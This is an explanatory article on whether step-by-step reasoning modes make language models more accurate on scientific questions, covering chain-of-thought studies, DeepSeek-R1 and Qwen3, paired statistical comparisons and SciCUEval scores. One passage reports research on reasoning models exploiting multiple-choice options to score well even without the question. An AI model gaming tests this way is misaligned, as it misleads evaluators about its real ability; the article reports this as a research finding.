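# Do step-by-step reasoning modes make language models more accurate on scientific questions?

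## What reasoning modes are and what scientific questions demand

A reasoning mode is a setting in which a large language model writes a chain of intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it answers a question by continuing the text. Models that write out long reasoning first have become much better at mathematics and programming, but the benefit for science is less settled. Some scientific questions are calculations, but many depend on remembering a fact, finding one figure in a table, or combining information from two papers, and written reasoning may not help equally with all of these. SciCUEval, a test that supplies scientific tables, graphs and texts as evidence, raised this issue for questions of that kind.

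### Direct answers and reasoning traces

A language model writes in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response to a prompt x is therefore the product p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on to the last token, where y₁ is the first token of the response, y₂ the second, and so on.

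When a model answers directly, its first few tokens are the answer, so it has to do all the work while computing them. A reasoning trace is text the model writes before its final answer. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the model gets more rounds of computation and can use its own earlier results. In an example from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a direct response is "1854", while a response with a trace is "1856 minus 2 equals 1854". In the paper's experiments, direct answers began within the first 60 characters, and traces on mathematical problems commonly delayed the answer by several hundred characters.

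An early mistake also stays in the input, and later steps can build on it. A trace is not a transcript of a mind at work. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a detailed study of such traces, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) call them "thoughts" but explicitly do not assume that they resemble human thoughts.

### From prompts to training

The first reasoning modes were only prompts. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed models a few worked examples before the question, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Researchers call both methods chain-of-thought prompting.

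Two years later, Sprague and colleagues studied where chain-of-thought prompting helped. They took the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy rose from 56.1 to 56.8. The team did not count this as a success because a chain of thought also uses more computation.

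They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets, among them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics. They sorted the MMLU questions by a crude marker, whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. In their summary, direct answers were almost as accurate as chains of thought unless an equals sign appeared. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fit that summary well. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, and 94% of that gain came from the tenth or so of questions with an equals sign. Other models fit less well. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 4.2 points, 2.4 from questions with an equals sign and 1.8 from the rest. That works out at a rise of some 23 points on the questions with an equals sign and about 2 points on the others. Across the 14 models, questions without an equals sign contributed between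 −0.5 and 5.4 points, though for half of the models the figure was 1.2 or less.

Much of physics and chemistry falls on the mathematical side of this divide. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 3.1 70B's score in chemistry from 40.5% to 64.0%, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's score in physics from 27.9% to 41.4%. The same study also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, which is about what guessing yields, so these results cannot show whether the prompting helps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later measured GPT-4o at about 50% on GPQA's Diamond subset, so the low scores probably reflect the study's set-up more than the models' ability.

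Sprague and colleagues also investigated why step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics by separating planning from execution. On GSM8K-Hard, a set of school word problems altered to use large numbers, Llama 3.1 70B got 12.8% right when it answered directly. When it wrote a plan as a short program and then answered at once, it got 15.8%. Working through the plan step by step raised the score to 49.7%, and running the program in a Python interpreter raised it to 68.0%. Planning alone helped little here, and the benefit came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results, which ordinary software does better than the model.

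So far, this section has covered only prompts. The meta-analysis left out models trained on chains of thought, but the question now has to include them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent one, but the company didn't publish its traces or its training method. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with visible traces and publicly available weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

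DeepSeek-V3 is a natural comparison for DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, which has 671 billion weights. A base model only continues text, and developers then shape how it answers in a second phase called post-training. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one that its developers trained to write long reasoning before answering. V3 is a standard model, which its developers did not train to do this. It may still write a few steps of working, but it rarely explores alternatives or goes back over a failed attempt.

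Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the long traces arose. They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, and questions that had checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, and nothing graded the reasoning. The training algorithm then scored each response against its group:

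A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward of one response, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with a positive A become more likely. If 4 of the 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula doesn't include length, yet responses grew steadily longer during training and came to include checks and second attempts. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself then went through further rounds of training, on readable examples of reasoning and on ordinary tasks such as writing.

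The gains over V3 were not confined to mathematics:

| Test | What it asks | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| FRAMES | Questions on long documents | 73.3 | 82.5 |
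| DROP | Questions on supplied passages (F1, a score for overlap with the right answer) | 91.6 | 92.2 |

These differences do not measure the effect of the trace alone, because R1 and V3 had different post-training throughout. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate V3's training examples in mathematics, programming and logic. In a trial on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, such examples raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 and doubled the length of its responses. V3 therefore learned some of R1's reasoning patterns, which probably narrows the gap between the two models.

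A hybrid model, in which one set of weights can answer with or without a reasoning trace, allows a closer comparison. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one. Users switch Qwen3's reasoning mode on or off in the query or in the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a query. The team enabled this by mixing examples with and without reasoning in the later stages of training. Qwen3 also has a "thinking budget", a form of reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes. The Qwen team reports consistent improvement as the budget grows. However, Marjanović and colleagues tested Qwen3 on mathematics and found signs of a best reasoning length beyond which accuracy falls, as they had with R1.

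Newer models have long outperformed all three, but the older models remain useful for research because their weights are public and their developers described the training in some detail.

### Closed-book, contextual and multi-source questions

An invented example shows what a scientific question can demand. Suppose that the enzyme orvase loses half its activity every 40 minutes at 70 °C, and that enough papers mention this for it to appear in language models' training data. A chemist wants to know how much activity orvase keeps after two hours at that temperature. Two hours is three 40-minute periods, so the activity halves three times and one eighth remains.

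If she asks without attaching anything, the question is closed-book, and the 40-minute figure must come from the model's memory. GPQA, MMLU and both versions of SimpleQA are closed-book tests.

If she attaches a table of half-lives for orvase and a mutant form, each at 60, 70 and 80 °C, she has asked a contextual question, which the model is meant to answer from material supplied with it. Only one of the six half-lives is the answer. The other five are distractors, supplied material that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question.

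A multi-source question is a contextual question that requires facts from two or more entries or documents. The chemist might attach the table and a report on a juice factory that uses orvase, and ask how much activity is left after the factory's heating step. The table gives the half-lives, but only the report gives the temperature and duration.

### Recall, locating, search and inference

A reasoning trace could improve the chemist's chances of getting a correct answer at four points. The first is *recall*, retrieving a fact stored in the model's weights. On the closed-book version, a trace might name the bacterium and then its family of enzymes, and each addition might make "40 minutes" more likely to follow. The trace might also produce "30 minutes" early on and carry the error to the end. R1's results on obscure facts rose 5 points in English and fell 4 in Chinese, so they don't clearly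 show which effect is stronger.

With the table attached, the model no longer needs to remember the value, but it still needs *locating*, which means finding the relevant passage or entry in the supplied material. A trace can help by spelling out the row and column (orvase rather than the mutant, 70 °C rather than 60) before giving the value. A very long input or trace may make this harder. Marjanović and colleagues saw R1 occasionally lapse into incoherent text in such cases.

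*Search* means finding documents in an outside collection, as when the chemist attaches no documents but gives the model access to a library of papers. The model might note in its trace that the first paper covers only 60 °C, then run a second query. R1 as first released could not use search engines, so search did not contribute to the scores above.

The remaining step is *inference*, deriving what is neither in the memory nor in the material. Dividing 120 by 40 and halving three times is symbolic inference, where Sprague and colleagues found the large gains. But the chemist's factory question may also require judging whether a half-life measured in a laboratory buffer holds in acidic juice, which no equation settles. Sprague and colleagues' results were much weaker for linked facts in plain language. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking several facts, chain-of-thought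 prompts brought no overall improvement. GPT-4o gained about 3 points and Qwen 2 72B, a forerunner of Qwen3, lost about 13.

An accuracy score combines these abilities. R1's 12-point lead on GPQA Diamond could come from better recall, better inference or both, and its 9-point lead on FRAMES from better location of information or better inference. Guo and colleagues faced the same difficulty when R1 also beat V3 in the social sciences and humanities. The result surprised them, and they suggested that long reasoning might help the model understand the question better, but they reported no experiment testing this.

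### Grounding

An answer is grounded when it depends on the supplied evidence, so that it changes when the decisive evidence changes. A correct answer may not be grounded. Suppose the chemist attaches her table and the model correctly answers "one eighth". The model may have met the 40-minute figure in training, in which case it could have given the same answer without the table. A trace that cites the table does not show that the model used it, because a model can write "according to the table" in front of a number from memory.

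The chemist can check whether the model is using the table by editing it. If she changes the half-life of orvase at 70 °C to 60 minutes, two hours contain two half-lives, so a grounded answer becomes one quarter. A model that still answers "one eighth" is not relying on that entry. If she deletes the entry and nothing else in the material supplies the figure, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. This distinction matters in science because the attached paper is often newer than the model's training data or contradicts an older result.

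A grounded answer can still be wrong. The model may use the edited half-life of 60 minutes but halve the activity three times instead of twice. Or the table may contain a misprint, such as 400 minutes for 40, which would lead a grounded answer to put the remaining activity at about four fifths. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 usually followed the supplied text when it contradicted the model's stored knowledge, even where the text was false, and that its traces often included comments on the conflict. Following the text is what a reader with a new paper wants, but it also passes on errors such as a misprint in a table.

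## How a gain from reasoning is measured

The gain from a reasoning mode is the difference between two scores, one with a reasoning trace and one without. Its size depends on which models are compared, how many questions they answer and how the researchers obtain an answer "without reasoning". Obtaining that answer is the hardest part of the measurement.

### Scores and units

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. For questions that a model should decline to answer, researchers report a rejection rate, which is the share it declines. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rejection rate, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy on answerable questions.

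A gain in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. If accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, the gain is 7 percentage points, or 11.7% of the original accuracy. The error rate falls from 40% to 33%, a relative drop of 17.5%. A claimed improvement of "17.5%" can therefore be the same result as a gain of 7 points.

### Five designs, from least to most control

The weakest design compares two unrelated models, only one of which reasons. The models also differ in size, training data and post-training, which can affect scores more than reasoning does. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports GPQA scores for the hybrid model Qwen3-8B and an older standard model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The older model scored 30.2%, while Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% with its reasoning mode on and 47.9% with it off. Comparing the older model only with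 Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode would suggest that reasoning adds 29 points, but turning the mode on in Qwen3-8B added only 11.

Comparing a reasoning model with a standard model from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1 with V3, controls for size and early training but not for post-training. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, covers several such families. The reasoning version usually scored higher, but in the Ministral family it scored lower than the standard version on almost every dataset. *Medmarks* could not determine whether the cause was forgetting, different training data, too little training or a problem with the rewards.

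Comparing a hybrid model with its reasoning on and off also removes the difference in post-training, but with reasoning off it may not behave like a model that never learned to reason. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on mathematics: one on responses with reasoning traces, one on responses without them, and a hybrid on a mixture of both. On MATH-500, the version trained with traces scored 86.7% and the version trained without them scored 53.1%, a gap of 33.6 points. The hybrid scored 86.1% with reasoning on and 77.4% with it off, a gap of 8.7 points. With reasoning off, it wrote almost 3,000 tokens per answer, compared with 430 for the version trained without traces.

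Researchers can also compare one model at low and high reasoning effort instead of turning reasoning on and off. The difference shows what extra reasoning adds, but not how much the first few hundred tokens helped. Both settings must be tested on the same questions, because models write more when a question is hard. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,100 tokens on easy GPQA Diamond questions and 17,900 on hard ones, so longer traces would be associated with wrong answers even if the extra length helped. SciReas-Pro, a set of science questions selected because higher effort helps on them, will show a larger gain than an unselected set.

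The most controlled design is to train the same base model in two ways. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen3 model respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of responses or the other. With general training material, using the responses with reasoning instead of those without it raised the largest model's score from 82.3% to 90.4% on general multiple-choice questions and from 53.6% to 74.7% on open-ended mathematics. It lowered the smallest model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 49.6% to 43.5%.

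Even in this design, the amount of training was unequal, because responses with traces were 5 to 20 times as long. If the teacher still reasoned with its reasoning mode off, the "direct" training examples also contained that reasoning. The result also shows how much training on traces helps, which may differ from how much a trace helps a finished model.

The same design has produced a null result in science. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3-4B base model with and without reasoning traces. The version trained with traces scored 80.5% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for the version without, but on GPQA Diamond the scores were 30.3% with traces and 31.0% without. Guessing yields 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the test may have been too hard for these small models to reveal a difference.

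### A paired comparison worked through

Suppose that a hybrid model answers the same 200 questions with its reasoning mode on and off:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | 110 | 24 | 134 |
| **Reasoning wrong** | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy is 60% without reasoning and 67% with it. The gain of 7 percentage points comes entirely from the 34 questions that the model answers correctly in only one setting. Of the 200 questions, it answers 24 correctly only with reasoning and 10 only without it, so the gain is (24 − 10) / 200 = 0.07.

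How far could this figure be off? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. Each question gets a difference score, which is +1 if only reasoning was right, −1 if only the direct answer was right and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.07, and the variance is

s² = [24 × (1 − 0.07)² + 10 × (−1 − 0.07)² + 166 × (0 − 0.07)²] / 199 = 0.166

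The standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.166 / 200) = 0.0288. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, to each side of the 7-point gain, from about 1.4 to 12.6 points.

The exact McNemar test approaches the same data from another side. If reasoning made no difference, each of the 34 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either setting, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 24 or more heads in 34 tosses is

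[C(34, 24) + C(34, 25) + … + C(34, 34)] / 2³⁴ = 0.012

where C(34, 24) is the number of ways to choose 24 items from 34. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.024, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Now suppose that a paper reports only the two accuracies. The reader has to treat them as independent, and the standard error becomes

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.048

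Without pairing, the interval widens to 7 ± 9.4 points, which includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 560 questions in each setting to match the precision of the paired one. Pairing helps because mostly the same questions are easy or hard in both settings. The paired interval can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. If 44 questions were answered correctly only with reasoning and 30 only without it, the gain would still be 7 points, but the paired interval would be ± 8.4.

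*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) applies the McNemar test to reasoning modes, but on the American law school admission test rather than on science questions. Of 1,037 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 38 correctly only with reasoning and 3 only without it, a gain of 3.4 percentage points (p < 0.001). On a newer test of 77 questions, the gain was larger, at 5.2 points, but it came from just 4 questions answered correctly only with reasoning and none only without it (p = 0.125).

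These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Tests that supply reading material often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a test of this kind.

Models also answer differently from one run to the next. *Path-Lock Expert* includes two evaluations of the released Qwen3-4B on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Reasoning added 4.0 points in one and 10.3 in the other, though the average response lengths also differ, so the settings may not have been identical. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, using two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and using four cut it by half. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging can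 reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

Comparing many models also means that some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. With that correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Baselines that already contain reasoning

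Statistical methods cannot correct a comparison in which the "direct" answers contain reasoning. Some prompts call for it, as in MedEvidence, a test on clinical studies in which every model is prompted for a rationale. Many models also show their working without being asked.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that only 4 had prevented this. They then tested two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens.

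The difference was dramatic for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, even with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, a chain-of-thought prompt added 2.7 points to its requested answers and 16.0 to its forced ones. The reason is that 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and such long answers tend to be about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers. If w is the share of long answers, then roughly

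gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Firmer instructions helped only partly. Twenty-nine smaller models still wrote long answers a third of the time when told not to show any working "under any circumstances".

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compared eight hybrid models in pairs on school mathematics, and changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from its reasoning mode in 11 of the 28 pairs. Neither baseline is perfect, since cutting a reply short can itself disturb a model. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several supplied Wikipedia passages and so come closest to multi-source questions in science. Many correct answers there are long names, so length no longer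 indicated reasoning. The median gain from chain-of-thought prompts on that test was only 0.7 points.

The problem is becoming harder to avoid because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models. Researchers have to find their own way to get an answer without reasoning.

### Leakage between modes and Path-Lock Expert

Leakage is reasoning that a hybrid model produces while its reasoning mode is off. When users switch off Qwen3's reasoning mode, the block reserved for the trace stays empty, but the model may still reason in the visible answer. Wang and colleagues had another language model check the off-mode answers of three Qwen3 models on mathematics and GPQA Diamond, and it classified 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning. Some answers also contained second thoughts, marked by words such as "wait" and "hmm". The prompt may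 be partly responsible, because the example printed in the paper begins "Please reason step by step".

The team first tried to reduce leakage through training. They used more examples, a larger share of direct answers, and a first phase with only reasoning traces. On MATH-500, this cut the average answer with reasoning turned off from 1,085 tokens to 585, but some leakage remained. They suspected that the two modes interfere with each other because both use the same weights.

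Wang and colleagues' next attempt, Path-Lock Expert, gives each mode some weights of its own. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. Path-Lock Expert has two copies of the feed-forward network in every layer. A control word in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response, and both modes share the rest of the model. During training, responses with traces change only one copy, and direct responses change only the other. The resulting model has about 1.67 times as many weights as the original but does no more computation per token.

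The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in this way on 54,000 examples, half of them with reasoning traces, and trained an ordinary version on the same data for comparison. With reasoning off, Path-Lock Expert scored 45.9% on GPQA Diamond and the ordinary version scored 46.0%. But Path-Lock Expert averaged 736 tokens per answer, while the ordinary version averaged 2,514, and it used words such as "wait" 0.2 times per answer instead of 5.3. With reasoning on, Path-Lock Expert used about 15,000 tokens and scored 49.5%, a gain of 3.6 points over its score with reasoning off.

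On these science questions, the leaked text seems to have made answers longer but no more accurate, and removing it did not reveal a larger gain from reasoning. This is quite different from the Qwen4-Max result on mathematics. But it comes from only one small model, and 736 tokens are still enough to hold plenty of working that a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss. When the team started from the hybrid Qwen3-4B instead, off-mode answers shrank to about 400 tokens and accuracy fell from 42.8% to 40.0%. The team regards the GPQA results as evidence of better control over the modes, not of a general improvement in accuracy.

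### Answers lost in scoring and found in the options

Scoring rules can make the gain from reasoning look smaller or larger than it is. Long traces sometimes reach the token limit before the model gives an answer, and the scoring program then marks the question wrong. One version of Qwen3-4B in *Path-Lock Expert* averaged 16,384 tokens on GPQA Diamond with reasoning on, exactly the limit. It scored 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the score mostly reflects missing answers. Formatting errors can instead lower the score without reasoning. In school mathematics, a large Qwen model in Ariel and colleagues' study left out the box that the prompt required in about 31,000 of 38,000 direct answers. A strict scoring program rejects such answers even when they are correct, which inflates the apparent gain from reasoning.

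Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA have a different weakness, because a model can work backwards from the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options. They measured exploitation as

E = (accuracy with options − 1/m) − accuracy without options × (m − 1)/m

where m is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 60% right without options. If it guessed among four options on the rest, it would reach 70%. If it actually scores 90% with options, E is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, the 20 points that guessing cannot explain.

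Models with more than about 50 billion weights scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Strict marking may explain some of this, since free-text answers had to match the reference under a fixed rule. But the reasoning models also beat every standard model when they saw only the options, without the question. Their average lead in that test was 12.6 points, and it fell to 5.3 when the researchers replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. Part of a reasoning model's lead on GPQA could therefore come from eliminating wrong options, which doesn't help a chemist who asks an open question.

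A test can also be too easy to show a large gain. In Ku's study, GPT-5 answered 95.5% of the 1,037 questions correctly without reasoning, so no method could have added more than 4.5 points. Reasoning added 3.4 points, which means it removed about three quarters of the errors.

### Unequal token cost and NoThinking

Reasoning uses more computation, and a fair comparison may have to account for that. Qwen3-8B scored 11 points higher on GPQA with reasoning, but it used 7,451 tokens per question instead of 1,365. With that many tokens, it could have answered each question directly several times.

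Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a method they call NoThinking. Their main model was a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. The researchers filled the block reserved for the model's reasoning trace with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and closed it, so the model went straight to the solution. The solution may still contain steps, so NoThinking removes the long exploration but not all written reasoning.

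They measured success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all questions. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 30%, the same as ordinary accuracy, pass@2 is 53% and pass@5 is 92%. A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer, as a program that checks proofs can. Few scientific questions come with such a checker, and on a four-option test blind guessing already reaches a pass@4 of 68%.

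Without a token limit, NoThinking used a fifth to a half as many tokens as normal reasoning. It was as accurate on formal proofs, but on most of the mathematics and programming tests it was less accurate at pass@1 and caught up only as k grew. Ma and colleagues then gave both methods similar token budgets and made the model answer immediately when it reached the limit. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal reasoning 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was ahead at pass@1, but NoThinking was ahead from pass@2 onward.

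The result at 700 tokens mainly shows that a model answers poorly when its reasoning is cut off. It does not show that reasoning is useless when the model has enough tokens to finish, and none of the tests used scientific questions.

Reasoning can also be compared with a larger model that answers directly and uses the same amount of computation. Boizard and colleagues found that the larger model usually did better, whether they matched computation in training or in use. Models trained on reasoning traces came closest on open-ended questions, where those with at least 7 billion weights could match or beat the larger models. On the team's two physics tests, one multiple-choice and one open-ended, reasoning was again competitive at equal computation only on the open-ended one.

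## Model comparisons on supplied tables, graphs and texts

SciCUEval measures how well language models answer scientific questions from supplied material. Its developers ran DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same 11,343 questions and sorted the questions by the ability they require. The results therefore show which abilities account for R1's lead over V3, which a single score on GPQA or FRAMES cannot show, although the developers did not set out to isolate the effect of a reasoning mode.

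### How the questions work

Of the ten question sets, four draw on tables of materials, isotopes, molecules and proteins, four on knowledge graphs, and two on research texts. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between pairs of things, for example that the protein GDPD3 is present in lymph nodes.

SciCUEval gave a language model some entries or a paper and had it write a question and answer. It then mixed the evidence with similar distractors, 200 to 300 for each question on a table or graph and about five for each question on texts. The task is much like answering a chemist's question about one enzyme in an attached table of 250.

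The team distinguishes four abilities:

| Ability (and SciCUEval's name for it) | Questions | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating ("relevant information identification") | 4,104 | What is the chemical formula of compound mp-775760? | Find one row and copy the formula, LiFeF3 |
| Integration ("multi-source information integration") | 3,011 | Which of these four isotope entries has the largest energy? | Find four rows and compare them |
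| Inference ("context-aware inference") | 2,154 | Why does a layer of gallium antimonide reduce defects in gallium arsenide grown on silicon? | Choose the explanation that fits the methods and results in a paper |
| Absence detection ("information-absence detection") | 2,074 | How many sites does material mp-768851 have? (Its row is missing.) | Decline to answer |

GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller version of GPT-4o, made an error even on a locating question. For mp-775760, it used the right column but the wrong row, and answered C17H20ClN3O2S. The absence questions are locating questions from which the team removed the entry with the answer.

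The integration and inference categories overlap. One inference question on a knowledge graph asks how two biological processes are related, and the model has to link two entries through a third process that both mention, so it is also a multi-source question. Another inference question asks for every material in a table with a certain crystal symmetry, which is closer to locating information repeatedly than to drawing a conclusion.

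Models such as GPT-4o checked that each answer followed from the evidence, and five PhD-level researchers then reviewed the questions. They judged 90.83% to be clear, correct and suited to the ability being tested. The review took one week and cost $3,300, or 30 cents a question. That comes to about 11,000 questions, or about 2,200 per reviewer if each question had one reviewer. The finished test is roughly the same size, so some of the 9% that the reviewers faulted may still be in it.

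### Scores of 18 models

The team tested 18 models, the newest of them from spring 2025. The table gives ten of them, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Locating | Integration | Inference | Absence detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.72 | 94.13 | 72.78 | 79.44 | 11.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 64.69 | 88.29 | 53.87 | 64.38 | 43.57 |
| GPT-4o | 61.52 | 89.72 | 54.90 | 65.97 | 19.51 |
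| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.20 | 82.95 | 50.85 | 47.29 | 49.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.50 | 90.80 | 49.80 | 60.53 | 6.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.57 | 77.81 | 47.54 | 57.68 | 14.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.65 | 77.61 | 54.16 | 58.52 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.80 | 81.05 | 45.44 | 47.76 | 6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.62 | 69.92 | 42.95 | 50.34 | 9.02 |
| ChemDFM-8B | 36.80 | 45.49 | 22.23 | 46.40 | 19.31 |

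The other eight models scored between 12.16% and 51.16%. The four models specialised for science, including the chemistry model ChemDFM, scored lowest. Some of their errors were unrelated to understanding. For example, ChemDFM can read at most 8,192 tokens, so it failed on a question that came to 13,432 tokens with its papers, and the team counted this as a wrong answer.

The two models that used a reasoning mode, R1 and Qwen3-8B, took the first two places, and the team concluded that explicit reasoning gives a clear advantage. R1's scores support this, but Qwen3-8B scored lower than GPT-4o on locating, integration and inference, and overtook it only because it declined far more of the unanswerable questions. Excluding those questions and weighting the other three kinds by number of questions gives R1 about 84%, GPT-4o 73%, Qwen3-8B 72% and V3 70%.

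Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, matches a model with 671 billion, and its reasoning mode may be part of the reason. That effect can't be measured directly because there is no SciCUEval score for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The nearest standard model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B, is from an older generation, and on GPQA, comparing Qwen3-8B with an older standard model overstated the effect of its reasoning mode by 18 points.

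Reasoning alone also cannot explain why Qwen3-8B declined so often. R1 reasons too, but it declined only 11.75% of the unanswerable questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model from Anthropic, had the highest rejection rate.

### Where R1's lead over V3 comes from

R1 and V3 have the same base model, so they are the best pair in the table for judging the effect of reasoning. Their overall scores differ by 12.2 points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with so many questions. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is only about ±1.2 points.

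How much each ability contributes to the gap depends on the difference in scores and on the number of questions:

contribution = (R1's score − V3's score) × number of questions of that kind / 11,343

| Ability | R1's lead, in points | Share of questions | Contribution, in points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 3.33 | 36% | 1.2 | 10% |
| Integration | 22.98 | 27% | 6.1 | 51% |
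| Inference | 18.91 | 19% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Absence detection | 5.70 | 18% | 1.0 | 9% |
| Total | | | 11.9 | 100% |

About half of R1's lead therefore comes from questions that combine several entries. Only a tenth comes from questions that require finding a single entry, although these are the most numerous. V3 already answered 91% of them correctly, so R1 could gain at most about 9 points on them.

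The contributions add up to 11.9 points instead of the published 12.2, mainly because V3's published score for each ability is an unweighted average over the ten sets. A set with 97 absence questions therefore counts as much as one with 259. Recalculating the contributions set by set gives a total of 12.1 points, with 49% from integration and 11% from locating, so the results hardly change.

Other figures in the paper are less consistent. On the materials table, GPT-4o's scores for the four abilities imply an overall score of about 60%, but the paper gives 68.79%. Qwen2.5-7B's detailed results on the two text sets are identical to its results on two of the knowledge graphs. R1's and V3's scores are within about a point of each other.

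### Comparing four rows without written working

Most of the integration gap comes from the tables. For the materials table, the team told the question-writing model to name four materials and ask which had, for example, the highest density, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. V3 scored 24.7% and R1 69.0%. On the protein table, V3 scored 22.9% and R1 65.4%, and on the other two tables R1 led by 31 and 36 points.

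V3 could find single rows in the same table, answering 93.3% of the locating questions on materials correctly. If it found each of four rows independently at that rate, it would find all four about 76% of the time (0.933⁴), three times its actual score. Its errors seem to come from collecting and comparing the four numbers.

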